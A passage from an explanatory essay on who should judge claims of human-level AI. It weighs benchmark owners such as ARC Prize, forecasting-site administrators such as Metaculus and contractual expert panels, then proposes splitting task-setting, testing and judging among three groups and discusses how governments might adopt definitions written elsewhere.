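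The owner of a benchmark is more independent of the company it tests. ARC Prize measured Astra under published rules and then said what the result didn't prove, which an advertiser probably wouldn't have done. But it is already considering what its next benchmark should test, including open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. An owner who is always preparing a harder test could withhold the AGI label indefinitely. ARC Prize can answer that it stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before any model did well on it, so it didn't change the standard after seeing Astra's score.

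A forecasting site's administrators have to follow written conditions, so they are hard to sway with an announcement. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was still open on 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Huang's post. But the administrators can apply the conditions faithfully and still reach a misleading verdict, because the four tasks may be a poor measure of generality. The experts on a contractual panel could use their judgement about a broad concept, but the public can't read the whole contract or appeal against their decision.

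Dividing the work among three groups would avoid some of these faults. One group could set the tasks and collect the human baseline, another could test the machine, and a third, with no money at stake, could decide whether the result met the criterion. ARC-AGI-3 already separates the developer from the tester. For a definition that requires a body, the testers would also have to choose the kitchens used in the tests and observe every attempt.

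Most governments will have to respond to definitions that other people wrote. Aguilera Briones cites 19 Latin American countries that account for about 6.6% of world output but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. In his view, a country can safely adopt a foreign definition instead of writing its own if it can examine the assumptions, certify results itself and refuse later changes. A ministry with a rule about "human-level" AI could then ask which humans and which tasks a company means before accepting its announcement.
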